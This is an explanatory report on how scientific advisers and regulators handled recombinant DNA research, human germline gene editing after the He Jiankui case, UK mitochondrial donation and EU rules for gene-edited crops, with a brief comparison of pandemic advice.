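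The scholars Sheila Jasanoff and Stephen Hilgartner led another comparison, which covered health, economic and political responses. In an interim report in January 2021, their group sorted countries into three patterns: control, consensus and chaos. The group attributed much of the difference to politics and to relations between citizens and the state before the pandemic, and doubted that a good plan was enough. That doubt is supported by a 2019 international index, which had rated the United States, the UK and the Netherlands the three best-prepared countries in the world. But the group was writing before most people had been vaccinated and before the Delta and Omicron waves, so some of its judgements may have come too early.

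### Why the countries are hard to compare

Death rates are a poor measure of scientific advice because they also depend on factors that advisers didn't control. Stockholm's schools had their winter holiday in the last week of February 2020, when many families were skiing in the Alps. The Swedish Corona Commission cites studies showing that European regions with a holiday that week had appreciably higher excess deaths that spring than regions with holidays in other weeks. New Zealand is a group of remote islands that could close its borders, and South Korea had experience with MERS.

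Swedes also acted on their own. Mobile phone data show that they were already moving around much less in March 2020 before the agency asked them to work from home. A country whose people trust one another and can work from home may do well even if official advice is slow.

How well a country appears to have done also depends on when it is judged. At times in the spring of 2020, Sweden's death rate was among the highest in Europe, yet its excess mortality over 2020 and 2021 together was among the lowest. The official reviews also had different purposes. The Dutch Safety Board does not assign blame, while New Zealand's government set up the second phase of its inquiry after public complaints about what the first had left out. With some 20 countries and at least as many differences between them, nobody can isolate the effect of an advisory system on deaths. The timing of events within one country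 is firmer evidence. Sweden, for example, lost 55 days to an argument about who would pay for tests.

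## How did committees keep the rules for recombinant DNA up to date?

When biologists began joining DNA from different species in the early 1970s, nobody had fallen ill from it and nobody knew whether anyone would, whereas advisers on Covid-19 could count infections. The US government wrote strict rules and gave a standing committee the job of revising them. By 1980 officials were changing the rules about every three months, which is very fast for regulation. The committee found it harder to stay useful once the technique was used on patients.

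### From a pause to a rulebook

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from the monkey virus SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 can turn human cells cancerous in the laboratory. Microbiologists urged him to call off the experiment, and he did so in early 1972, according to Peterson's *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (2010). Many researchers entering the field had trained as biochemists and had little experience handling dangerous microbes.

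At a specialist conference in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described a much easier way to join DNA, and the participants voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks. The Academy appointed a committee under Paul Berg. In July 1974 the committee published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), which asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The committee admitted that the risks were only potential and that it had few data on them.

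It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that many scientists protested but that everyone observed the pause.

About 150 scientists from 15 countries met at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed that most recombinant DNA work should resume under safeguards, but that scientists should continue to defer the most dangerous experiments. NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) first met the day after the conference closed. It adopted draft guidelines that December, and NIH's director announced the final version on 23 June 1976, according to Singer, one of the organisers of Asilomar. The guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations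 they replaced.

Three years passed between the 1973 conference and the guidelines. That delay would be dangerous for a technology that anyone could use freely, but scientists had already stopped the experiments that worried them most, and from 1975 they could follow the Asilomar recommendations while they waited. In the growth formula, the pause did not shorten the delay, D, but it greatly lengthened the doubling time, T.

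### Matching precautions to risk

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) proposed in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They called their grades provisional and expected later evidence to move some experiments to a higher or lower grade.

| Risk | Example of an experiment | Main precautions, added to those above |
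|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that swap genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not normally swap genes | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates a spray |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses, mammals or birds into bacteria | Gloves, inward airflow, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
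| High | Giving a virulent human germ resistance to more drugs | Air locks, showers, treated waste, rigorously tested bacteria |
| Deferred | Copying toxin genes, or DNA from highly dangerous germs | None thought adequate |

Physical containment keeps microbes inside the room, while biological containment makes them unlikely to survive if they get out. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* explains that the 1976 guidelines graded the two separately. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary hospital laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Biological containment ran from EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli*. For the higher grades, researchers altered K-12 so that it needed nutrients that are scarce in nature and was sensitive to sunlight and bile. They then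 had to send data on how well it survived to the RAC. The guidelines listed the combination of physical and biological containment that each kind of experiment needed.

This design suited a field with changing evidence, because officials could move one kind of experiment down a level without rewriting the other rules. It also gave scientists a reason to develop safer bacteria, since Berg and colleagues had suggested that better biological containment could justify lighter physical containment.

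Each university had a biosafety committee to oversee its own laboratories, so the RAC did not have to review every experiment. The RAC advised on the rules and on difficult cases, and the director of NIH made the final decisions. The rules were not law, but NIH could enforce them on the scientists it funded, and other federal agencies soon adopted them.

### How the rules came down

The RAC began drafting looser rules in the spring of 1977, less than a year after the first set. In June, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. About 80% of recombinant DNA studies used K-12, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress (Johnson, 1982).

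NIH published a draft of the new rules in September 1977 but did not issue the final version until 22 December 1978. In between, it held public hearings and further workshops on animal viruses and plant diseases. It also mailed a 136-page proposal to more than 2,500 people, of whom 170 replied. The new rules lowered the containment level for most experiments and exempted the safest ones.

The NIH guidelines also included a procedure for changing them. Anyone could propose an amendment, which NIH had to publish at least 30 days before a meeting of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC). The committee then discussed it in public and voted, and an NIH official made the final decision. NIH published 13 sets of changes between April 1979 and August 1982.

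NIH also paid for experiments to test the original fears. In the best-known experiment, scientists put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into K-12 and gave the live bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. In 1983, Talbot reported that laboratories had produced millions of recombinant DNA clones in more than ten years without a demonstrated hazard.

NIH did not exempt all research with K-12 until July 1981, four years after the Falmouth workshop. If the experts at Falmouth were right, many laboratories spent those years on precautions they did not need. This was probably a less serious mistake than exempting the research too early, since a laboratory can easily drop a precaution but cannot recall an organism that has spread.

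In 1981 the biologists David Baltimore and Allan Campbell proposed making the National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines a voluntary code. A working group disagreed, and in February 1982 the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) voted 17 to 3 for a version that relaxed the rules but kept them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

### Britain's advisory group

Within a month of the 1974 letter, Britain's research councils had set up a review and the Medical Research Council had told its staff to observe the pause, according to *Regulatory Oversight of the Use of Genetically Modified Organisms* by Taylor, an official of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator. A second working party then wrote a code of practice, and the government set up the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG) in 1976.

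Hansard (1976), the record of Parliament, lists 13 initial members, among them two from the companies Beecham and ICI, and includes a promise to add members representing employees. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the national federation of unions, nominated four. Employees had a clear interest because laboratory workers would be the first people exposed to a dangerous organism.

From 1978, the British government also required anyone doing recombinant DNA work, including private companies, to notify GMAG and HSE. Inspectors could use GMAG's guidance as their standard. The United States had no such national law for companies.

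Compulsory notification raised the problem of trade secrets. In December 1977 GMAG agreed to a six-month trial in which only members who had no conflict of interest and had signed a confidentiality declaration would see commercially sensitive proposals. The TUC's nominees abstained and at first did not sign, according to Hansard (1978). By mid-February three of the four had signed and were taking part. Signing limited what they could tell the workers they represented about industry's plans.

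GMAG also graded experiments differently. The Americans listed types of experiment, whereas GMAG came to use a formula associated with Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers of Asilomar. Cottam, in *Risk Assessment and Control in Biotechnology*, describes the version that GMAG's successor used:

risk = access × expression × damage

Access is the chance that the organism will colonise a person's body. Expression reflects how much of the inserted gene's product the organism will make, and damage reflects how much harm that product could do. Assessors gave each factor a negative power of ten, multiplied the three, and matched the result to a containment level. If access is 10⁻⁶ and the other two factors are each 10⁻³, the risk value is 10⁻¹². If the scientist switches to a weakened strain that is a thousand times less likely to colonise anyone, the value falls to 10⁻¹⁵, which may allow a less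 expensive laboratory.

A formula can grade a new kind of experiment before a committee adds it to a list. But the numbers were largely judgements, and the formula multiplies their errors. If each of the three factors is ten times too low, the estimated risk is a thousand times too low. The University of York now tells its researchers not to rely on the scheme, because in many cases it did not reliably indicate the containment needed, especially for newer and more complex modifications.

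The government abolished GMAG in 1984. A minister told Parliament that experts increasingly thought the hazards, "though real, are less than had been feared" (Hansard's *Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group*). An advisory committee under the Health and Safety Commission replaced GMAG, partly because large-scale industrial use was growing.

The legal rules changed more slowly than the guidance. Britain's 1978 regulations covered making modified organisms but not using them later in industry or field trials, and their definition of genetic manipulation became outdated. The government replaced them in 1989. British law had covered private companies from the start, but it was much harder to amend than NIH's guidelines. Companies voluntarily gave notice of large-scale work and releases in the meantime, so the gap mattered less than it might have.

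### Gene therapy

In the 1980s the RAC began reviewing proposals to put genes into patients. It debated them in public, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, reviewed the same trials confidentially. Patients could therefore hear experts argue about a treatment before anyone tried it.

NIH came to see this as duplication, and in July 1996 it proposed abolishing the RAC (NIH, *Recombinant DNA Research*, 1996). The proposal drew 71 written comments from companies, patient groups, ethicists, past and present RAC members and others (NIH, 1997). NIH kept the committee but gave up its own power to approve individual trials. The RAC could still discuss an unusual trial in public, but only the FDA and the hospitals' own review boards could stop one.

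In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with an inherited liver disease, died of a severe immune reaction to a modified virus carrying a working copy of the gene he lacked. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania had infused him with it four days earlier. NIH then found that researchers using the same type of virus had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events to the agency. The RAC could not have kept up with the safety evidence because most of it had not reached the committee. NIH's revised reporting rules took effect on 19 December 2001 (NIH, 2002), 27 months after Gelsinger's death.

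By December 2013 gene therapy was no longer so new, and the Institute of Medicine, the medical arm of the US National Academies, advised NIH to limit the RAC to exceptional trials that other regulators could not assess adequately. The change took effect in April 2016, more than two years later. A typical amendment in 1980 had taken NIH about three months, but those amendments adjusted containment levels and did not change the committee's purpose. In April 2019 NIH ended the RAC's review of trials and replaced the RAC with a committee that advises on emerging biotechnologies in general.

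### The case against self-regulation

Most critics of Asilomar object to who set the agenda. According to Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, the organisers explicitly excluded military uses and the genetic engineering of humans. They knew about these issues. Berg had corresponded with the bioethicist Leon Kass, and an earlier meeting at Asilomar in 1973 had discussed the ethics of genetic engineering (*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Magazines also covered the subject that year (*Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*).

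The best defence of the organisers' decision to exclude wider questions is that 150 people could agree on laboratory safety in a few days but would not have agreed on the future of human heredity. The exclusion was harder to justify once a permanent committee had time for those questions. In June 1982 the RAC decided not to add a ban on making biological weapons with recombinant DNA, because it thought the 1972 international convention already covered this. The Soviet Union had signed that convention and was secretly developing such weapons, though a ban in NIH's guidelines would almost certainly not have stopped it.

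In *The international politics and operational control of potentially dangerous technology*, Russell (1984) studied 32 countries and 11 international organisations and found that scientists generally kept the most influence despite the political controversy. In the US, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) began with 14 members, all scientists. It added two lay members in 1976, and the 1978 rules expanded it to 25 members, including at least six with expertise in fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment.

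*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that self-policing by scientists was only a small part of how recombinant DNA research was governed. On the evening NIH announced its guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on the research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The city then halted the riskier work and appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business. None of them had known anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended in January 1977 that the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with a few extra restrictions. It took about as long as an academy panel might, and reached conclusions close to those of the experts. The city later became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

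The NIH guidelines left a gap in private industry, where compliance was voluntary. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. NIH added a section on voluntary compliance to the guidelines in January 1980, and by 1983, 51 companies had registered their biosafety committees. Several also asked permission to grow more than 10 litres of modified bacteria, for example to make insulin. This suggests that these companies took the guidelines seriously, but it was hard to tell how many others did not take part.

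Other scientists thought the precautions were excessive. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter but soon changed his mind, and he voted against the final statement at Asilomar with Stanley Cohen and Joshua Lederberg. Later evidence supported their view of the danger, but nobody had it in 1975, and Berg and colleagues had said that many of the hazards might prove less serious than they suspected.

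Historians reassessed the episode around its fiftieth anniversary in 2025, after it had become a model for other proposals, including a moratorium on editing human embryos. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* dates the first warnings to the summer of 1971, when some eighty people at a summer school in Sicily discussed Berg's plans until midnight. Counting from then, scientists took three years to call for a pause, compared with 13 months counting from the 1973 conference. *Getting democracy wrong* (2024) argues that the history of Asilomar-style meetings shows the limits of self-regulation by scientists and industry. The anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 made pathogen research and biological weapons one of its main themes.

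## Why did expert advice not prevent the first gene-edited babies?

The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference left the genetic engineering of humans off their agenda, and scientists returned to the subject forty years later. In March 2015, a group of American experts advised against editing embryos to start a pregnancy, more than three years before the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had done it. Chinese rules already prohibited the experiment. But the American experts had no authority over a fertility clinic in China, and the Chinese officials who did apparently learned of the work from the news.

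CRISPR is a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point. Scientists adapted it from a defence that bacteria use against viruses. A short strand of RNA guides a cutting enzyme, usually Cas9, to the DNA that matches it. The cell repairs the cut, and the repair can disable a gene or, if the scientist supplies a template, rewrite it. Older tools could also edit genes, but CRISPR needs only a few hundred dollars' worth of supplies, according to MIT Technology Review. Editing somatic cells, such as blood or liver cells, affects only the patient. Germline editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos, so the resulting child can pass the change on to descendants. The enzyme can cut in the wrong place, and it can edit some cells of an embryo but not others, a fault called mosaicism. Mosaicism is hard to rule out because doctors can test only a few cells of an embryo they mean to implant.

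### Advice that came early

On 24 January 2015 a group of scientists, lawyers and ethicists, all from the United States, met in Napa, California. They included Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had both helped to organise Asilomar. Their recommendations appeared in *Science* on 19 March, according to the Innovative Genomics Institute's *IGI bioethics forum addresses concerns about CRISPR research*. The group wanted scientists to strongly discourage any clinical use of germline editing, even in countries where it might be legal, while a wider discussion took place.

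A month later, Junjiu Huang and his colleagues in Guangzhou published the first paper on edited human embryos. They had chosen embryos that could not develop into babies. They injected 86, of which 71 survived, and tested 54. The enzyme had cut the target gene in 28 of these, but only four carried the replacement DNA the team had supplied. Experts had already advised against using the method, and the paper showed how far it was from being safe.

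The US, British and Chinese academies then held a summit in Washington. Its organising committee, which Baltimore chaired and which included two scientists from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, issued the National Academies' statement *On Human Gene Editing* on 3 December 2015. The committee defined "clinical use" to include research on patients, so a first attempt would count as clinical use even if it was called an experiment. Baltimore said the committee had declined to use the words "ban" or "moratorium", according to Xconomy's *Gene Edit Summit Leaders Stop Shy Of Call To Ban Germline Changes*.

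In February 2017 a different committee, appointed by the US National Academies, published a full study, *Human Genome Editing*. The two documents differ more in wording than in reasoning.

| | December 2015 | February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Clinical use is "irresponsible", "unless and until" conditions are met | Trials "should be permitted only within" a strict framework |
| Safety | The relevant questions must be resolved | Credible data on risks and benefits, and close oversight during trials |
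| Public opinion | "Broad societal consensus" on the proposed use | Continued reassessment, with broad public participation |
| Purpose | No fixed limit | Only serious disease, and only without reasonable alternatives |
| Position at the time | No proposed use meets the conditions | Much more research is needed first |

"Not unless" and "only if" are logically equivalent, and both committees thought that nobody should go ahead yet, but the public's role changed. In 2015, disagreement in society about germline editing was in effect enough to block it. The ten conditions of 2017 require public participation but not agreement.

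The 2017 committee also changed the tone, writing of trials that "caution does not mean they must be prohibited". *Committee Says Human Genome Editing Ethically Permissible Under Certain Conditions* reports that Alta Charo, one of the committee's chairs, said moving heritable editing from "unthinkable" to "maybe, but only if" was the clearest break from earlier norms.

### Was it a green light?

Critics immediately took the report as support for germline editing. In the Center for Genetics and Society's *New Human Gene Editing Report is "Unsettling and Disappointing"*, Marcy Darnovsky, who runs the campaign group, called the recommendations a "green light" expressed in cautious language. The group quoted the key recommendation only as far as the word "permitted", leaving out the "only" that followed, although it did mention that there were conditions. Less hostile readers also took the report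 as support. The Scientist reported that the committee broadly backed germline editing with substantial oversight.

He Jiankui read it the same way. His March 2017 ethics case for the project described the US academies as having approved, "for the first time", the editing of embryos to treat serious disease. MIT Technology Review's *Who has the authority to say yes or no to gene-modified babies?* notes that the academies are not a regulator and had cautioned that the technique was not ready for people. *Did a Permissive Scientific Culture Encourage the 'CRISPR babies' experiment?* (Dickenson and Darnovsky, *Nature Biotechnology*, 2019) adds that he had been an invited speaker at several meetings on gene editing.

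So the critics were right about how he would use the report, but it is less clear that the report changed what he did. In findings that the state news agency Xinhua published in January 2019, Chinese investigators said his private project team started in June 2016, eight months before the report came out. They also found that his certificate of ethical approval was fake. If so, probably no hospital reviewer ever considered his argument about the academies.

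He Jiankui's experiment also did not meet most of the ten conditions. He tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, in embryos whose fathers had HIV. Doctors could already prevent infection at that stage by washing the sperm, which was a reasonable alternative. CCR5 does not cause a disease, and the committee had allowed only changes that produce versions of a gene common in healthy people. Scientific American reports that he mostly failed to make the change he wanted, and links the gene to vulnerability to flu and West Nile virus.

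The wording of the US academies' 2017 report probably helped He Jiankui justify his experiment rather than motivating it. A flat "no" would have been harder to quote in his defence, and the committee admitted that terms such as "serious disease" and "reasonable alternatives" were necessarily vague. When the scandal broke, the National Academy of Medicine published *U.S. NAS and NAM Presidents Issue Statement on the Second International Summit*, in which the two presidents regretted that he had not followed guidelines such as those of 2017 but accepted that the world needed "more specific standards".

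Benjamin Hurlbut, a bioethicist at Arizona State University, told *MIT Technology Review* that scientists keep describing their work as basic research with no bearing on clinical use, which postpones the question of whether anyone should use it. Hurlbut also objects to the portrayal of He Jiankui as a lone rogue. In Daverman (2019), *Jiankui He, the Man Who Edited China Embryos*, he calls He "a product of his environment", and the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Preetika Rana describes a system that rewards people for breaking barriers. This explanation is plausible, but many scientists worked under the same incentives and only one is known to have made a gene-edited baby.

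### What Chinese rules required

Since 2003 the Chinese health ministry's standards for fertility clinics had banned genetic manipulation of eggs, sperm and embryos for reproduction. Research guidelines from the same year allowed scientists to grow embryos in the laboratory for up to 14 days but not to place them in a womb. A hospital's own ethics committee had to approve research on patients. As written, these rules were stricter than anything the summit had asked for.

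However, these were ministry rules, and breaking them was not a specific criminal offence. The main check was the hospital committee's certificate, which turned out to be fake. China also barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction, but the investigators found that the team had evaded this rule by sending other people to take the volunteers' blood tests.

No one outside the project was responsible for checking whether such work was under way. The organisers of the second summit, in Hong Kong, had invited He Jiankui to speak, but he did not tell them about the births. Some scientists abroad knew what he intended, and a few objected in private, but none raised a public alarm. According to GEN's *CRISPR's China Crisis*, the story came out two days before the summit, when Antonio Regalado of MIT Technology Review reported on documents in a Chinese trial registry. By then the twin girls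 were about a month old.

At the summit Baltimore called the work irresponsible and spoke of "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community". He and the British biologist Robin Lovell-Badge, a fellow organiser, later argued that the 2015 statement gave the organisers a standard by which to condemn the experiment, but conceded that the statement did not stop it (Baltimore and Lovell-Badge, in *The Value and Limits of Statements from the Scientific Community*).

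The Chinese authorities punished He Jiankui quickly but took longer to change the law. At the end of 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for "illegal medical practices", and the government banned him from reproductive work (Zhai, 2023). The court had to use an offence meant for people who practise medicine without a licence. China made implanting a gene-edited embryo a specific crime in March 2021. That was 27 months after the scandal and more than five years after the Washington summit, which the Chinese Academy co-hosted, and almost all of the delay was decision lag.

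### Another report, another summit

The Hong Kong organisers again called clinical use irresponsible, but in the same statement they said it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards trials. George Daley, the dean of Harvard Medical School and a member of the organising committee, told the summit that prohibition had clearly been called for in 2015, then reviewed the progress since (Daley).

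In a December 2018 editorial, the heads of several academies argued against an outright ban. Victor Dzau, president of the US National Academy of Medicine, told NPR that a ban "casts this huge dark cloud over the science" (Stein, 2018). The editorial also called for an international way for scientists to report work that broke accepted standards, which might have helped a year earlier.

In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a moratorium on clinical germline editing. Governments would promise not to allow it for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it first gave public notice, examined the case openly and established that its society broadly agreed. Four of the eighteen, including Berg, had sat on the 2015 committee that avoided the word "moratorium".

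A moratorium alone probably would not have stopped He Jiankui, because he was already breaking Chinese rules. The better argument for a moratorium is that a public promise gives governments a reason to pass enforceable laws before someone tries to create a gene-edited baby.

The academies chose a commission instead. Lovell-Badge said that the 2017 report had dealt with principles and that the new body should deal with "practical details", such as how to check whether an edit had hit its target. In the National Academies' *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (September 2020), the commission advised against attempting a pregnancy until scientists could make precise changes reliably, without unwanted ones. It said the first uses should be for couples with little or no chance of having a healthy, genetically related child. It also proposed a permanent international panel to keep reviewing the evidence.

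The World Health Organization (WHO) published its governance framework in July 2021, 32 months after the scandal, and also called for a way to report unethical research. At the third summit, in London in March 2023, the organisers called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time" and said the necessary governance was still not in place. Baltimore and Lovell-Badge know of no further attempts to make edited babies, but hesitate to credit the summits.

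The 2015 committee had asked for a permanent forum. Instead, there were three summits in eight years and a series of one-off studies, each by a new group. The groups mostly agreed about safety, but none had any power over clinics.

### Companies in the United States

In May 2025 organisations representing the cell and gene therapy field, including the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable genome editing. They had a commercial interest in avoiding another scandal, which could damage treatments that edit only a patient's somatic cells, but that does not make their advice wrong.

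Start-ups soon announced plans to do the opposite. NPR (2025) reported in August that Cathy Tie, a biotechnology entrepreneur, was the first to publicly announce a company's plan to try to produce gene-edited babies. Undark (2026) lists Bootstrap Bio and Preventive as having similar ambitions, along with Tie's company, which became Manhattan Genomics. *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing* (Palmgren, 2025) reports that, as of November 2025, neither Manhattan Genomics nor Preventive had named the diseases or methods it had in mind.

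Two of the startups closed because of money problems and quarrels before any regulator stopped them. Bootstrap Bio shut down in late 2025 and Manhattan Genomics in March 2026. On 19 March, Tie launched a successor, Origin Genomics, which promised to work only in the United States and under an independent ethics board. Stein (2026) reported in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that the company was testing its technology on cells by September.

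Gene-editing methods have since improved. In June 2026 newspapers reported that researchers at Columbia University had used base editing, which changes single letters of DNA with less damage than the original CRISPR method, in embryos that nobody intended to implant (Gefen (2026), in *Scientists edited DNA in human embryos*). In November the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argued that reversible edits undermine the case for a prohibition (*Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026)). Their argument addresses the 2015 committee's worry that changes would be hard to remove once they were in the population. It does less to address the risk to the first child, who would have to live with a mistake at least until someone could correct it.

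Since December 2015, the US Congress has attached a clause to its spending bills that bars the FDA from acknowledging any application for a trial with edited embryos. The 2017 committee objected that the clause made review impossible and would push the work to other countries, including some with no regulation. The clause does block a legal trial, but it also prevents the agency from telling careful proposals from reckless ones and from gaining experience in judging them.

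Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which give patients access to unapproved treatments, as a way around the federal restrictions, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*. This route looks legally weak because a state cannot override federal drug law, but it would matter more if the federal government decided not to enforce that law.

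### Mitochondrial donation in the UK

Britain dealt very differently with a related technique, mitochondrial donation. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, carry a small amount of DNA that children inherit from their mothers, and faults in it can cause fatal disease. Doctors move the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. A girl born this way can pass the donor's mitochondria to her own children, so the change is heritable, although the method does not use CRISPR or alter the nuclear genes.

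The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) licenses every fertility clinic and every laboratory that works on human embryos in the UK. In 2008 Parliament changed the law so that ministers could propose an exception for mitochondrial disease. In 2011 the health secretary asked the HFEA for a scientific review.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2011 | First expert review finds no evidence that the techniques are unsafe, but lists experiments that scientists should do first |
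| March 2013 and June 2014 | The HFEA publishes public consultation results and advice, then a third scientific review |
| February 2015 | Parliament votes for the regulations, which take effect in October |
| December 2016 | After a fourth review, the HFEA allows clinics to apply |
| March 2017 | The HFEA licenses a clinic in Newcastle |
| May 2023 | The HFEA confirms the first births |
| July 2025 | The Newcastle team reports eight babies |

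Each panel reconsidered the same question with new evidence. By 2016, for example, laboratory work had shown that a trace of the mother's faulty mitochondria could sometimes multiply again, and the fourth panel suggested matching donors to mothers as a precaution. The panels worked much more like the US committee on recombinant DNA in its early years than like a summit held every few years.

Unlike the summits, the British licensing system made it a crime to treat a patient without a licence and required an outside body, the HFEA, to approve each patient individually. He Jiankui's project depended on a hospital certificate that he could fake, whereas a regulator's decision would have been much harder for a British scientist to forge. Because approval was legally possible, the Newcastle team also had good reason to bring its plans to the authority early.

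China licensed its fertility clinics too, so how well licensing works depends on the inspections and penalties behind it. The comparison also makes Britain look slightly better than it should, because replacing mitochondria is easier to permit than editing nuclear genes, which British law still forbids in embryos intended for pregnancy.

The process took almost six years from the first review to the first licence. Part of that time went to experiments the first panel had requested, and part to consultation and parliamentary business. MPs voted within about eight months of the third review. The eight years from licence to published results were spent more on treating patients and following up their babies than on advice. Even so, outsiders had little information during the two years between the HFEA's confirmation of the first births and the Newcastle paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

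Five of the eight babies had no detectable faulty mitochondrial DNA in their blood at birth, and the other three had levels well below those that usually cause disease.

The delay hurt a small number of families. The HFEA had approved 35 patients by July 2025, or four to five a year since 2017. If demand was similar earlier, each extra year of review delayed treatment for about that many women, and only about a third of those who began treatment went on to have a baby. A year could decide whether a woman near the end of her fertile years had a healthy child at all. But a careless first attempt could have harmed a child and discredited the technique for everybody else.

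The British timetable did not bind anyone abroad either. In April 2016, eight months before the HFEA let clinics apply, a Jordanian couple who had lost two children to mitochondrial disease had a baby through a form of the technique. Their doctor, John Zhang, was based in New York, but his team transferred the embryo in Mexico, which had no specific rules against it.

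## Why did the law on gene-edited crops lag behind scientific advice?

Plant breeders also use CRISPR, the DNA-cutting tool behind the gene-edited babies, but Europe's scientific advisers mostly complained that the rules for crops were too strict. In November 2018, the European Commission's chief scientific advisers said that the EU's law on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) was out of date. The EU adopted new rules for some gene-edited plants 91 months later, in June 2026, and will not apply them until July 2028. Some of the delay came from disputes that scientific evidence could not settle, but the Commission took more than half of the 91 months to propose a law.

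### A law about methods

The EU's main GMO law is a 2001 directive, but its definition of a GMO dates from 1990. It covers any organism, other than a human, whose genetic material has been altered "in a way that does not occur naturally by ...". Anyone who wants to sell a GMO must first get it through a risk assessment, then label, trace and monitor it.

The directive exempts organisms made by mutagenesis, which means changing an organism's DNA without inserting foreign DNA. Breeders have done this widely since the 1960s by exposing plants to radiation or chemicals and selecting useful mutants. Lawmakers wanted to exempt methods with a long safety record. Nobody was editing crop genes in 2001, so they did not specify whether the exemption would cover a tool that makes one chosen mutation.

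National authorities asked the European Commission about new breeding techniques in 2007. It set up a working group of experts, but they disagreed about some of the techniques and left the Commission with no clear plan, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group. *New plant breeding techniques* (AgroPages, 2015) reported that in October 2015 the Commission was still promising a legal opinion by the end of the year. The Commission then asked its scientific advisers for a report because the argument over legal status was taking too much time, according to a paper for the ACNFP, the UK's advisory committee on novel foods. The advisers published an explanatory note in 2017, when the legal question was already in the courts.

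In 2015, Confédération paysanne, a French union of small farmers, and eight other groups sued the French government for a ban on herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape produced by mutagenesis. France's highest administrative court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the directive covered. In its *Judgment of the Court* (25 July 2018), the EU court held that all mutagenesis produces GMOs and that the exemption covers only methods with a long record of safe use. Gene editing therefore came under the full GMO rules. The judges reasoned that it could have the same effects as inserting a foreign gene, and could produce new varieties much faster than the older methods.

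The Court's Advocate General, Michal Bobek, had concluded in January that mutagenesis was exempt in principle (Court of Justice of the European Union press release, 2018). The text could evidently support either reading. The Swedish plant scientist Stefan Jansson photographed his gene-edited cabbage before and after the ruling and said, "Yesterday it wasn't a GMO, and now it's a GMO" (quoted on the legal blog EU Law Analysis, 2018).

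### What the advisers said

The Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, responded the next day. In its *Statement on the European Court of Justice's ruling* (2018), vice-president John Skehel repeated the Society's long-standing view that rules should depend on the trait a plant has been given, not on how breeders produced it. The Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors responded on 13 November, 111 days after the ruling. In *A Scientific Perspective on the Regulatory Status of Products* (2018), the group called the directive "no longer fit for purpose" and recommended revising it.

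Their main objection was that two identical plants could face different rules. The directive exempts plants bred using radiation, even though radiation causes many random mutations and some unintended ones usually remain in the plants that reach the market. But the directive requires full authorisation for a plant with a single edited letter of DNA.

The rules were also hard to enforce. A laboratory can detect a known small change in a plant's DNA, but it often cannot tell whether CRISPR, radiation or chance caused it. A company applying for authorisation must supply a test that identifies its product, which is sometimes impossible. Inspectors would have the same trouble with imports from countries that do not regulate such plants.

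The ruling also did not deal with the farmers' original worry. Herbicide-tolerant crops can lead to heavier spraying and resistant weeds, but breeders can produce them by almost any method, including the exempt ones.

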